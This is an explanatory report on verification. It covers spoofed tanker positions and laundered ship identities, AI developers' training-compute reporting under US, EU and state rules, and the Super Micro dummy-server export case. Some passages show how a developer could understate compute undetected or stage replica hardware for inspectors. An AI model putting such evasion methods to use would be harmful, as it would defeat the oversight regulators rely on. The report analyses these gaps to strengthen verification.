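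Indonesia, Peru, Chile and Costa Rica publish national vessel tracking data, and in June 2026 fifteen governments signed a declaration promising more information about who owns fishing vessels and where they operate. Publishing tracking data lets outsiders compare reported positions with radar images, but it may also restore crews' reasons for hiding their positions.

VMS is still cooperative surveillance, so authorities also need radar, aircraft or patrols to find vessels whose device is missing, broken or disabled.

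## Tankers that broadcast false positions to evade sanctions

A fishing vessel that stops transmitting leaves a gap in its track that analysts can search for. A tanker carrying oil for Iran, Venezuela or North Korea has a strong reason to avoid such a gap, because banks, insurers and ports may check its movements before doing business with it. Many crews therefore keep the transponder on and broadcast a false position or another ship's identity.

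The *Tulip*, a Panama-flagged tanker, apparently broadcast false positions along the west coast of Africa for almost six months in 2021, according to an Associated Press investigation in the Taipei Times (2022). Internal documents from Venezuela's state oil company indicated that it loaded 450,000 barrels of fuel oil in the first half of September. A search for gaps in its track might have found nothing wrong.

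IMO guidelines let a master switch AIS off if transmitting might endanger the ship, for example where pirates are active, so a ship that stops transmitting may be acting lawfully. Deliberately broadcasting a false position breaks international radio regulations, IMO requirements and the main treaty on safety at sea, according to RNT Foundation's *Oil Tanker off Venezuela Faking Location* (2025). A crew that broadcasts a false track instead of switching AIS off is less likely to be noticed but commits a clearer offence.

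### Borrowed identities

A false identity can let a banned ship enter port openly. *Unmasked* (Boling, Kuo and colleagues, 2021), a report for the research nonprofit C4ADS, divides a ship's identity into three parts. The registered identity is the record attached to its IMO number, which is supposed to stay with the ship for life. The digital identity is what the ship broadcasts over AIS, and the physical identity is its appearance and dimensions.

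In what C4ADS calls identity tampering, a crew changes only the ship's broadcast or appearance. A database check can often expose this, because the ship no longer matches its registration or two ships are broadcasting the same number. In identity laundering, the operators also corrupt the register by fraudulently obtaining a new IMO number for a ship that does not exist, for instance by presenting an old ship as newly built. C4ADS found at least 11 ships involved in such schemes.

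When a tanker's register entry, its broadcast and the name on its hull all agree, comparing them cannot show whether they are false. Comparing an AI developer's two estimates of its training compute has the same weakness.

The *Kingsway* shows how well this can work. The UN Security Council sanctioned the tanker in December 2017 for transferring fuel to a North Korean ship, banning it from ports worldwide. Taiwan refused to let it into Kaohsiung the following month. But in January 2021 it called at Kaohsiung under the registered identity of a ship that had never existed. South Korean authorities detained it that May.

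The operators of the *Kingsway* had made a visible mistake in 2018, when the ship exchanged identities with another disguised tanker in a Taiwanese port and both broadcast the same IMO number for two days. Boling and colleagues point out that the port authority or the flag registry should have been able to notice this, but the *Kingsway* sailed for another two and a half years.

The tanker *Subblic* used the identity of a real ship with a clean record. In January 2019 that ship stopped broadcasting in a Chinese bay, and three minutes later a supposedly new ship began broadcasting about 300 metres away. Two months later a company bought the old ship on paper, and the *Subblic* began using the old ship's identity. Satellite images later revealed the substitution. The *Subblic* reportedly delivered oil to North Korea at least 17 times in 2019 and 2020.

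The supposedly new ship had been built in 1986. An inspector on board would have seen its age at once, but the company that issues IMO numbers relied on documents. C4ADS recommended that applicants also supply hull and engine numbers, which are harder to alter, and that owners regularly submit new photographs.

Other forms of identity fraud have appeared since. S&P Global (2025), which sells shipping data, describes "zombie" vessels that adopt the identities of ships no longer in service. Recorded Future (2026), a commercial threat-intelligence company, found more than 36 fake websites, many of them impersonating national ship registries, and connected them to 17 vessels. An insurer who checks a ship's flag on one of these fake registries is relying on information supplied by the forger.

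### Tracks forged by outsiders

A false track does not prove that the ship's crew sent it. In Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* (2021), the analyst Bjorn Bergman identified nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly US and European, with suspicious sections in their AIS tracks. The messages in those sections shared a pattern with false tracks of nine Swedish navy ships.

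Bergman compared the tracks of 15 of these vessels, from seven countries, with satellite images. In the suspicious sections of the tracks, no ship was visible at its reported position. As a control, Bergman checked times when the same vessels' messages looked normal, and each time found a ship at the reported position. It is therefore unlikely that the images were empty because the satellites could not detect these ships.

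The navies had apparently not broadcast the false positions. Somebody may have generated them with a simulator and added them to the data that shore stations supply to tracking services, but Bergman could not establish who did it or how. In June 2021 false tracks showed a British destroyer, HMS *Defender*, and a Dutch frigate sailing from Odessa to a naval base in Russian-occupied Crimea. A live webcam showed that both ships were still in Odessa.

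The case against a shipowner is stronger if the ship was somewhere its operator had reason to hide, such as an oil terminal under sanctions.

### The *Skipper*

The best-documented recent case is the *Skipper*, a 333-metre tanker. The United States sanctioned it in November 2022, when it was called *Adisa*, over alleged links to Hezbollah and Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026), SkyTruth, a nonprofit that studies satellite data, examined the ship's AIS track from the start of 2025. It found three periods of false positions and blamed the operators for only two.

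The first episode lasted 33 minutes on 5 July, when the ship's reported position jumped to an Iranian oil terminal and began to circle. SkyTruth attributed this to outside interference with satellite navigation, which has become common and affects many users at once. RNT Foundation calls a false position "almost certainly an indicator of malicious activity", but such interference can also mislead honest crews.

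A few hours later the *Skipper* began broadcasting a track that did not resemble real ship movements, and it did so until 9 July. On 6 July a radar satellite detected no ship at the reported position. Paolo and colleagues had found that the same type of satellite detects more than 95% of ships over 50 metres long, so an empty image was at least about 20 times more likely if the *Skipper* was elsewhere than if it was at that position (1 / 0.05). TankerTrackers.com, which monitors oil shipping, identified the tanker at Iran's Kharg Island terminal on 8 July.

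The ship's broadcasts were accurate on its voyage to China and back, so a spot check in those weeks would have found nothing wrong. From 27 October to 8 December, its broadcasts made it appear to be drifting off Guyana. More than a dozen images verified in ABC News' *Satellite images suggest seized tanker 'deliberately' manipulated location data* (2025) placed it about 550 miles away, off Venezuela. It appeared to be loading at the José oil terminal on 14 November.

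On 10 December, US forces seized the tanker *Skipper* about 360 nautical miles from where tracking platforms showed it (Goodman and Biesecker, 2025, *Seizure of rogue oil tanker off Venezuela signals new U.S. crackdown*). The ship was also falsely claiming a Guyanese flag, which made it legally stateless and easier to intercept.

The images gave clearer evidence of where the ship had been than of what it had loaded and when. An analyst at Kpler, a trade-data company, told ABC News that the ship loaded 1.1 million barrels in mid-November. gCaptain's *U.S. Seizure of Shadow Fleet Tanker Skipper Ends Years-Long Sanctions Evasion Run*, also drawing on Kpler, reports that it loaded 1.8 million barrels on 4 and 5 December. The US Justice Department's *United States Seeks Forfeiture of Oil Tanker* gives the same amount but dates the loading to November.

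US regulators had watched the *Skipper* for years, according to CSIS's *Why Did the United States Seize a Venezuelan Oil Shipment?*, and Kpler had rated it high risk before the seizure. The US government alleges that the ship loaded more than seven million barrels of Iranian crude in about two years, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Seeks Forfeiture for Tanker and Oil Cargo Seized off Venezuela* (2026). The ship was under US sanctions all that time, but the United States was not willing to seize it until December 2025.

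Keeping the ship and its oil was expensive and legally difficult. In March 2026 the government asked a court for permission to sell both immediately, because storage costs would soon cancel out the cargo's value, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Seeks Immediate Sale of Shadow Tanker After Landing Crude Oil Cargo* (2026). The government reported in July that it had sold the cargo.

On 4 December 2026 a federal judge in Washington dismissed the forfeiture case. The government had relied on a rule that sends cases about property in a foreign country to the Washington court, but the judge held that the high seas are not a foreign country. The government can appeal, according to The Maritime Executive's *Court Dismisses US Forfeiture Claim for Oil Tanker Seized off Venezuela* (2026). The ruling concerned only the choice of court, so the allegations about false positions remain untested.

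### Checks that do not need a picture

A satellite may not pass over at the right time, so analysts also test the messages themselves, for instance by checking whether a ship could have sailed between two reported positions in the time available. False messages showed a US Navy survey ship, the *Bruce C. Heezen*, entering the Baltic on 23 September 2020. Four days later an apparently genuine message placed it off Virginia. Even in a direct line across land, the distance is about 3,500 nautical miles, so the ship would have had to average about 36 knots, far faster than such a ship can travel.

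Another test uses the location of the receiver. AIS signals travel roughly in straight lines, so a satellite can receive them only from ships above its horizon. If R is the earth's radius and h is the satellite's height, the horizon is at an angle θ from the point below the satellite, measured at the earth's centre, where

cos θ = R / (R + h).

For a satellite 600 kilometres up, θ is about 24 degrees, so it can receive messages from ships within about 2,700 kilometres of the point beneath it. A message that reports a position much farther away than that must have come from somewhere else. This exposed the *Tulip*, because the satellites receiving its messages were often thousands of kilometres from its reported position off Africa.

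The same test works for receivers on shore, whose normal range is at most about 60 miles. A receiver in Gdynia, Poland, supposedly picked up one of the false naval positions near Kiel, more than 300 miles away. But nearby stations reported other false positions in the same group, so the test would have missed them.

A tanker's draught, the depth of its hull below the waterline, can also reveal a hidden loading, because a loaded tanker sits several metres deeper than an empty one. The ship has probably taken on oil if its draught increases while it is supposedly drifting at sea. AIS messages include the draught, but the crew enters the figure by hand, so analysts need a photograph or a port's measurement to confirm it. Loading papers can identify the terminal. The Associated Press obtained such papers for the *Tulip* and the *Skipper*, but from inside Venezuela's state oil company, a source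 that regulators cannot count on.

### Counting the sanctioned fleet

Estimates of the number of tankers in this trade depend heavily on which ships are counted. FleetLeaks' *Russia's 'Shadow Fleet' Grows to 600 Vessels, EU Reports* (2026) explains that "shadow fleet" is a working label with no legal definition. The EU figure of about 600 covers Russia's fleet. In December 2025, CSIS, a US think tank, gave a figure of about 1,000 for tankers serving several sanctioned countries, including Iran and Venezuela. Ukrainian military intelligence listed 1,488 vessels in October 2026 on War & Sanctions' *Marine vessels*, but that list also covers ships accused of carrying weapons or stolen Ukrainian goods. As a party to the war, Ukraine also has an interest in listing many ships.

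These totals include only the cases analysts have caught, so they don't show how many tankers broadcast false positions. Analysts need an image or other evidence to confirm each case.

C4ADS (2025) used satellite images, AIS data, company records and leaked data to trace a network of 56 tankers that used false positions and swapped identities. Windward, which sells maritime intelligence, counted about 30 sanctioned tankers near Venezuela in December 2025 and said many were falsely flagged. Firms like Windward have the best data, but they gain customers when deception seems widespread. SkyTruth compared the *Skipper*'s track with publicly available satellite images and reached the same conclusion as the commercial firms.

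### Sanctions guidance, insurance and port bans

In May 2020 the US government warned shipping companies, banks and insurers to watch for ships that disable or manipulate AIS. A bank that checked only for gaps in transmission would have accepted the *Tulip*. A later white paper from the International Chamber of Commerce said that such advisories had made compliance more complex without giving enough detail.

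Some insurance and charter contracts also allow a company to withdraw if the crew switches AIS off without a good reason. These clauses can lead a dishonest crew to broadcast a false signal instead, and they offer little protection against a laundered identity. The *Xin Sheng Hai*, a cargo ship accused of carrying North Korean coal, sailed for a month as the *Talent Ace* before South Korea detained it in January 2018. During that month it reportedly obtained a Togolese flag and a classification society's services, and perhaps insurance from a German club.

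Port bans have a similar weakness, as the *Kingsway*'s return to Kaohsiung showed. A ban gives operators more reason to obtain a clean identity for a ship, and the ban works only if port officials check the ship itself as well as its papers.

Blacklisting individual ships also leaves their owners free to use others. By May 2025 the United States had sanctioned 43 of the 56 tankers that C4ADS traced, but nobody had publicly identified who controlled the network. The *Skipper*'s ownership was also unclear, with records pointing to the Marshall Islands, the Seychelles and an address in Nigeria. *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions* (Schuler, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the EU imposed sanctions on shipowners, managers and insurers behind Russia's fleet.

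### Whether detection changed behaviour

Detecting false tracks seems to have had little effect by itself on the Venezuelan oil trade. Analysts had been publishing examples for years, yet the country's oil production rose about 25% in the two years before the *Skipper*'s seizure. Illicit Venezuelan crude sold for about $15 a barrel less than legitimate crude, so a buyer would save about $27 million on 1.8 million barrels. Claire Jungman of the oil-analytics firm Vortexa told the Associated Press that physical seizure was "an entirely different category of risk" from false paperwork and fines.

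Boardings appear to have changed which false claims tankers make. In June 2026 the British Navy seized the *Smyrtos*, a tanker carrying Russian oil through the English Channel, and British authorities set out to prove that its Cameroonian flag was false. For two months afterward, Windward found, no falsely flagged tanker loaded Russian oil, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026). FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) gives another count, in which false flags fell from 120 to 48, but that count may include tankers that were not loading in Russia.

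Many ships adopted a genuine Russian flag instead. Lloyd's List Intelligence, a commercial data provider, counted 86 that did so between the start of July and early October, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026). The boardings probably hastened this change, which had already begun. The research group CREA had earlier counted 107 tankers joining the Russian register since January 2025, with a peak in December 2025, according to The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched* (2026).

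A Russian flag does not always protect a tanker from seizure. US forces seized the Russian-flagged *Marinera* south of Iceland in January 2026 after pursuing it across the Atlantic. MarineLink's *US Sells Seized Tankers for Scrap* (2026) reports that the US government later sold it for demolition. But the flag makes boarding riskier for European governments, and Russian warships have begun escorting tankers through the Channel.

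A tanker with a genuine flag can broadcast a false position, so fewer false flags do not necessarily mean more accurate tracks. Sanctioned tankers still carried 67% of Russia's seaborne crude in September 2026. That month, 50 Russian-flagged shadow tankers delivered oil, up from 22 a year earlier.

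## What AI developers report about training compute

International rules require large tankers to carry AIS, regardless of how their crews use it. Governments have begun to require reports from AI developers too, mostly from those whose models exceed a certain amount of training compute. The thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and some of the laws that use a threshold don't require developers to report how much training compute they used.

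### The US order of 2023

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), or Executive Order 14110, required companies to tell the federal government about models they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Anyone with a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The order set out no inspections to confirm these reports, which went to the government, not the public.

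A cluster counted as large if its chips shared one data centre and a fast network and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that maximum takes 100,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, they would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

A site with 50,000 of those chips would need 58 days for the same run, so its owner would have had to report the run but not the site. But the order did not specify which numerical precision to use, and such chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. The same 50,000 chips would have been right at the threshold if their owner had counted 8-bit operations.

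President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The Biden administration had proposed a detailed reporting rule for developers but never issued a final version. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, an explainer by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a second proposal that was also never finalized. It would have required cloud companies to identify and report foreign customers who tried to train large models on US computers. Those reports would have come from the owner of the machines instead of the developer, so they could have served as a partial check on what the developer said.

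In September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An auditor with access to a company's job records could test a compute figure far better than an outsider can. Under a voluntary accord, whether auditors can run such tests depends largely on what the companies let them see.

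### The EU's notification duty

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of expecting that it will, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*. The notification must include the estimated compute and how the developer calculated it.

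Developers plan large runs well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before training starts. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a law firm's summary, notes that the duty to notify can therefore arise before the model exists. An early estimate will often be wrong, but the regulator can compare it with the developer's later account.

The law presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk and places extra safety duties on its developer. A developer who disagrees can present arguments to the Commission, which makes the final decision. The developer of a large but harmless model therefore has a lawful alternative to understating the model's compute.

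The European Commission's guidelines let developers choose how to estimate training compute, provided that they judge the result accurate to within 30%. Outsiders cannot estimate it that accurately, but the margin still allows honest mistakes near the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A developer who estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 30% more, which is 1.04 × 10²⁵.

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to EUbusiness's timetable. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. PPC Land reports that the Commission can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million.

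These powers make a false declaration riskier than it was under the US order, but they do not amount to a routine check of every figure. Evaluating a model is also a poor way to check its reported training compute. An evaluator can run the model to learn what it can do and, with access to its internal files, could count its parameters. The Commission would need the developer's records to find out how many tokens the developer trained the model on and how many failed runs came first.

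The public does not see the figures. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a reader could usually infer that a listed model exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, but not by how much.

### State laws that use a threshold but collect no total

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. These developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses compute to decide which developers must publish safety plans and report incidents. Neither law, as signed, requires developers to publish their compute totals or file them with the state.

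Each developer therefore determines for itself whether the law applies. Publishing a framework under SB 53 implies that a company has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. If a company publishes nothing, it may be below the threshold or breaking the law, and the state receives no compute figure it could use to determine which.

| Rule | Threshold for a model | Who receives the compute figure | Means of checking it |
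|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023 to January 2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Federal government | No inspections set out |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Information requests, model evaluations, fines |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | No routine recipient | No figure to check |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | No routine recipient | No figure to check |

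### What belongs in the total

Near a threshold, whether a developer has to report can depend on the counting rules. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its main training run. It had already used an older model with 200 billion parameters to generate 2 trillion tokens of synthetic training text. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so this adds 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning adds another 1.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU threshold of 10²⁵, although the main run alone is 20% below it.

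It is harder to decide whether experiments count as training compute. A developer usually trains many smaller models to choose settings for the final one, and some large runs fail. For its Granite 3 8B model, IBM reported spending $4 million on processing data, $2 million on testing settings, $2 million on the final pretraining run, and $2 million on later training and related experiments. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, said its own model cost $7–8 million, of which about $6 million was for compute and $1.5 million for research and development. A figure for the final run alone would cover about a fifth of IBM's spending but probably most of Writer's.

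Some models also have two parameter counts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active ones, and the 6 × parameters × tokens rule applies to those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, so using the total would overestimate its compute by a factor of 18.

### What developers publish without being asked

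IBM's and Writer's breakdowns come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a survey that scores AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. Nine of these concern compute: the amount used in the final training run, the amount including research, the length of the run, the chips, the company that provided them, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how compute is divided among internal teams.

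IBM and Writer each received all nine points and were the only two of the 13 companies to disclose the compute used in their final training run. DeepSeek received four points, and AI21 Labs and Meta received two each. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI received one each, for naming the provider of their computers. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI received none. The average score was 26% of the possible points.

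The companies that published the most were not the ones regulators worry about most. Wan and colleagues point out that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclose the least. IBM's $2 million training run is tiny compared with those of the leading laboratories, and a company has less to lose by publishing a small number.

Developers can also stop disclosing their training compute, as AI21 Labs did. In 2024 it reported to the Index that training its model took 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP, but in 2025 it gave no figure. Between the two editions, companies' average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 to 40.69, and the number of companies submitting reports fell from 14 to seven. The drop in scores may partly reflect a harder test, since Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter.

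The Index's scorers judged whether a company had disclosed something and did not measure its computers, so a point does not prove that a figure is accurate. A company could even earn a point without giving a figure, by saying that it lacked the information and naming the supplier that had it.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found the same pattern in 2025's leading models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that had stopped publishing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for some of the systems that took the most resources to build. Parameter count and dataset size are the two inputs to the parameter-based estimate, and training time is one of the inputs to the hardware-based estimate.

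### Estimates by outsiders

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a summary of one chapter of that report, notes that training compute "can be estimated independently". This is true in that the estimator does not have to accept the developer's total, but the best inputs for the estimate still come from the developer.

The research group Epoch AI keeps the most widely used set of training compute estimates. In one count it identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. When developers published too little for a direct calculation, its researchers used benchmark scores to search for language models that might exceed that threshold. Image and video models had no standard benchmark, so the researchers considered users' preferences and how much computing power each developer had.

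Epoch AI labels its estimates according to whether it expects them to be accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. If an estimate in the least certain class is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU threshold, to 9 × 10²⁶, nine times California's. A regulator could use such an estimate to decide which developers to question, but not to prove that one of them had understated its compute by half.

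xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI extrapolated from earlier trends and expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These counts include only publicly announced models whose compute somebody can estimate, so they would leave out a model that a company trains and uses only internally.

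### Loss curves

In November 2026 OpenAI published an unusual set of internal data. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by how well they predict text after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. If a model assigns probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens that actually occur, its loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

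OpenAI's release covered 13 models, scored on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Twelve days after OpenAI's post, Kaplan (2026) replied by publishing Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data.

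A reader cannot convert these loss figures into FLOP. More compute normally lowers the loss, but so do better data and better training methods, and their effect can be large. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the small AI company Magic, reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute, or roughly half of what GPT-3 used. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Magic's run would then have used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and DeepSeek's about 8 × 10²⁴.

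Magic has an obvious interest in reporting a low figure, because it is advertising its efficiency. A developer just above a legal threshold would also benefit from a figure that is too low. If the efficiency gain is real, it also weakens compute estimates based on benchmark scores, since training a strong model no longer has to take as much compute.

Outsiders cannot easily repeat OpenAI's measurement either, because they would need both the private code and the models as they were before later training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), describes other difficulties. Loss covers only pretraining, and companies split text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. OpenAI changed its own method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published curve may not correct for that. The test sample was also small.

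Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who considers loss a better basis than compute for limits on AI progress, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. A fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP allows a more capable model each year. On this view, an accurate compute report still helps to find large projects, but it becomes a less reliable guide over time to how capable the resulting model is.

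### Why developers keep quiet

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. The competitive reason is easy to believe. Pachocki acknowledged that even the loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but decided that shared safety measures justified this. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies treat compute as a competitive advantage because they have invested so much in it.

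A compute total can also reveal how many tokens a model was trained on. Anyone who knows the model's number of active parameters can divide the total by six times that number to get the token count. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their training data, and a token count shows how much data they used.

The security argument for withholding information is stronger for some details than for others. The address and layout of a large cluster could help a thief or saboteur, but it is much harder to see how either could use the number of operations in a finished training run.

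Unclear counting rules also give companies a reason to disclose less. If one company publishes a total that includes experiments and synthetic data while its rival publishes only the final run, the more open company looks wasteful. A common definition would remove that disadvantage, and so would confidential reporting like that of fishing vessels through vessel monitoring systems (VMS).

Some companies that declined to take part in the Index gave weaker reasons. One said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a company serving businesses, although the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all serve businesses.

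### Testing the DeepSeek-V3 figures

DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to test its figures against each other. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.788 million hours of work by H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. The parameter-based estimate is

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

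about a third of the EU threshold. The chip-hours come to about 1.0 × 10¹⁰ seconds, so each chip would have averaged about 330 trillion FLOP/s. About 124,000 of the hours went to later stages of training. Leaving them out raises the average to about 343 trillion.

An H800 can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or twice as many 8-bit ones. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits. The average rate was about 33% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak, which is plausible for a large run on chips with deliberately slowed connections. The same calculation with all 671 billion parameters would require nearly 6,000 trillion FLOP/s per chip, three times the 8-bit peak, which confirms that the active parameter count is the right one to use.

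A false report could easily pass this test, though. If DeepSeek had falsely reported only one million chip-hours, the implied average speed would have been about 910 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 46% of the 8-bit peak. An expert might have found that impressive or suspicious, but could not have called it impossible. Only a claim below about 460,000 chip-hours would have implied a speed above the chips' maximum. A developer could therefore have hidden half of this run's chip-hours without producing a contradiction.

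Outsiders can check one of the inputs themselves. DeepSeek released the model's weights, the file containing all of its parameters, so anyone can count the parameters and see how many are active for each token. The number of training tokens and the chip-hours are known only from DeepSeek's statement. If a company keeps its weights private, outsiders cannot confirm the parameter count either.

### DeepSeek's other chips

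DeepSeek priced the chip time for one training run at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 an hour per chip. Many people took this as the full cost of creating the model, but DeepSeek's technical report expressly excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure may well be accurate for that run.

The dispute that followed was mostly about how many chips DeepSeek had. V3 trained on 2,048 H800s, which would take about 57 days to run the reported hours. In January 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, including H100s and the slower H20s. If so, the V3 run used about 4% of them for about two months. The technical report covers only that run, while SemiAnalysis estimated all the chips available to the company, so both can be right.

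US officials made the more serious accusation that DeepSeek had chips it was not allowed to buy. One told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had large numbers of H100s, which US export rules barred from China. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips of the newer Blackwell type. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such a scheme but would follow up any tip. An unnamed US official made a similar allegation to Reuters in February 2026.

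The V3 calculation cannot show whether the chips were H800s or H100s. The two perform the same arithmetic and differ mainly in the speed of their connections to other chips, so 2.788 million hours on either would give the same average rate. Investigators would have to trace the chips through sales records or an inspection.

In a supplement to its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, a reasoning model built on V3, DeepSeek later said it had also used Nvidia's older A100 chips to prepare for the experiments with a smaller model. The main R1 training ran on H800s, so a report limited to that run would have omitted the A100s.

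## Where AI chips are: staged inspections and location checks by signal delay

In March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia's AI chips. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to send restricted servers to China and of setting out fake ones for inspectors to find. An AI developer could likewise set out fake servers for inspectors to count at its declared site.

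### Thousands of dummy servers

The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the allegations.

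A company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and helped prepare false records showing that it would use them itself. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The department gave no total for what reached China, but at least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

The defendants allegedly set out thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working physical replicas, to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff. Some were in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, which enforces export controls. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, using a hair dryer to help remove and attach labels and serial-number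 stickers.

The second staging took place in December 2025, and Sun allegedly lied to the Commerce officer, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide for policymakers (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

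Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Chang had not appeared in court by October, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant, and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Sun's plea makes the prosecutors' account more credible, but no jury has tested the evidence, and the charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

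Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro, in August 2026 over other server exports to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). It is unclear whether that case is connected to the American one.

### What an inspector learns by looking

An inspector who sees a server with the right shape, label and serial number cannot tell from these features alone whether it contains working chips, or whether the serial number belongs to a machine that is now in another country.

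Checking more servers helps only if the check can tell a replica from a real one. Suppose that a fraction f of the servers are replicas and that the check exposes a replica with probability q. An inspector who examines n servers at random finds no replicas with probability

(1 − fq)ⁿ.

If 10% of the servers are replicas and the inspector switches on 30 servers, which always exposes a replica (q = 1), the chance of finding none is about 4%. If the inspector only looks at the labels and recognizes a good replica 2% of the time (q = 0.02), the chance rises to 94%. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already left for China. In a warehouse that held only replicas, switching on one server would have exposed the substitution.

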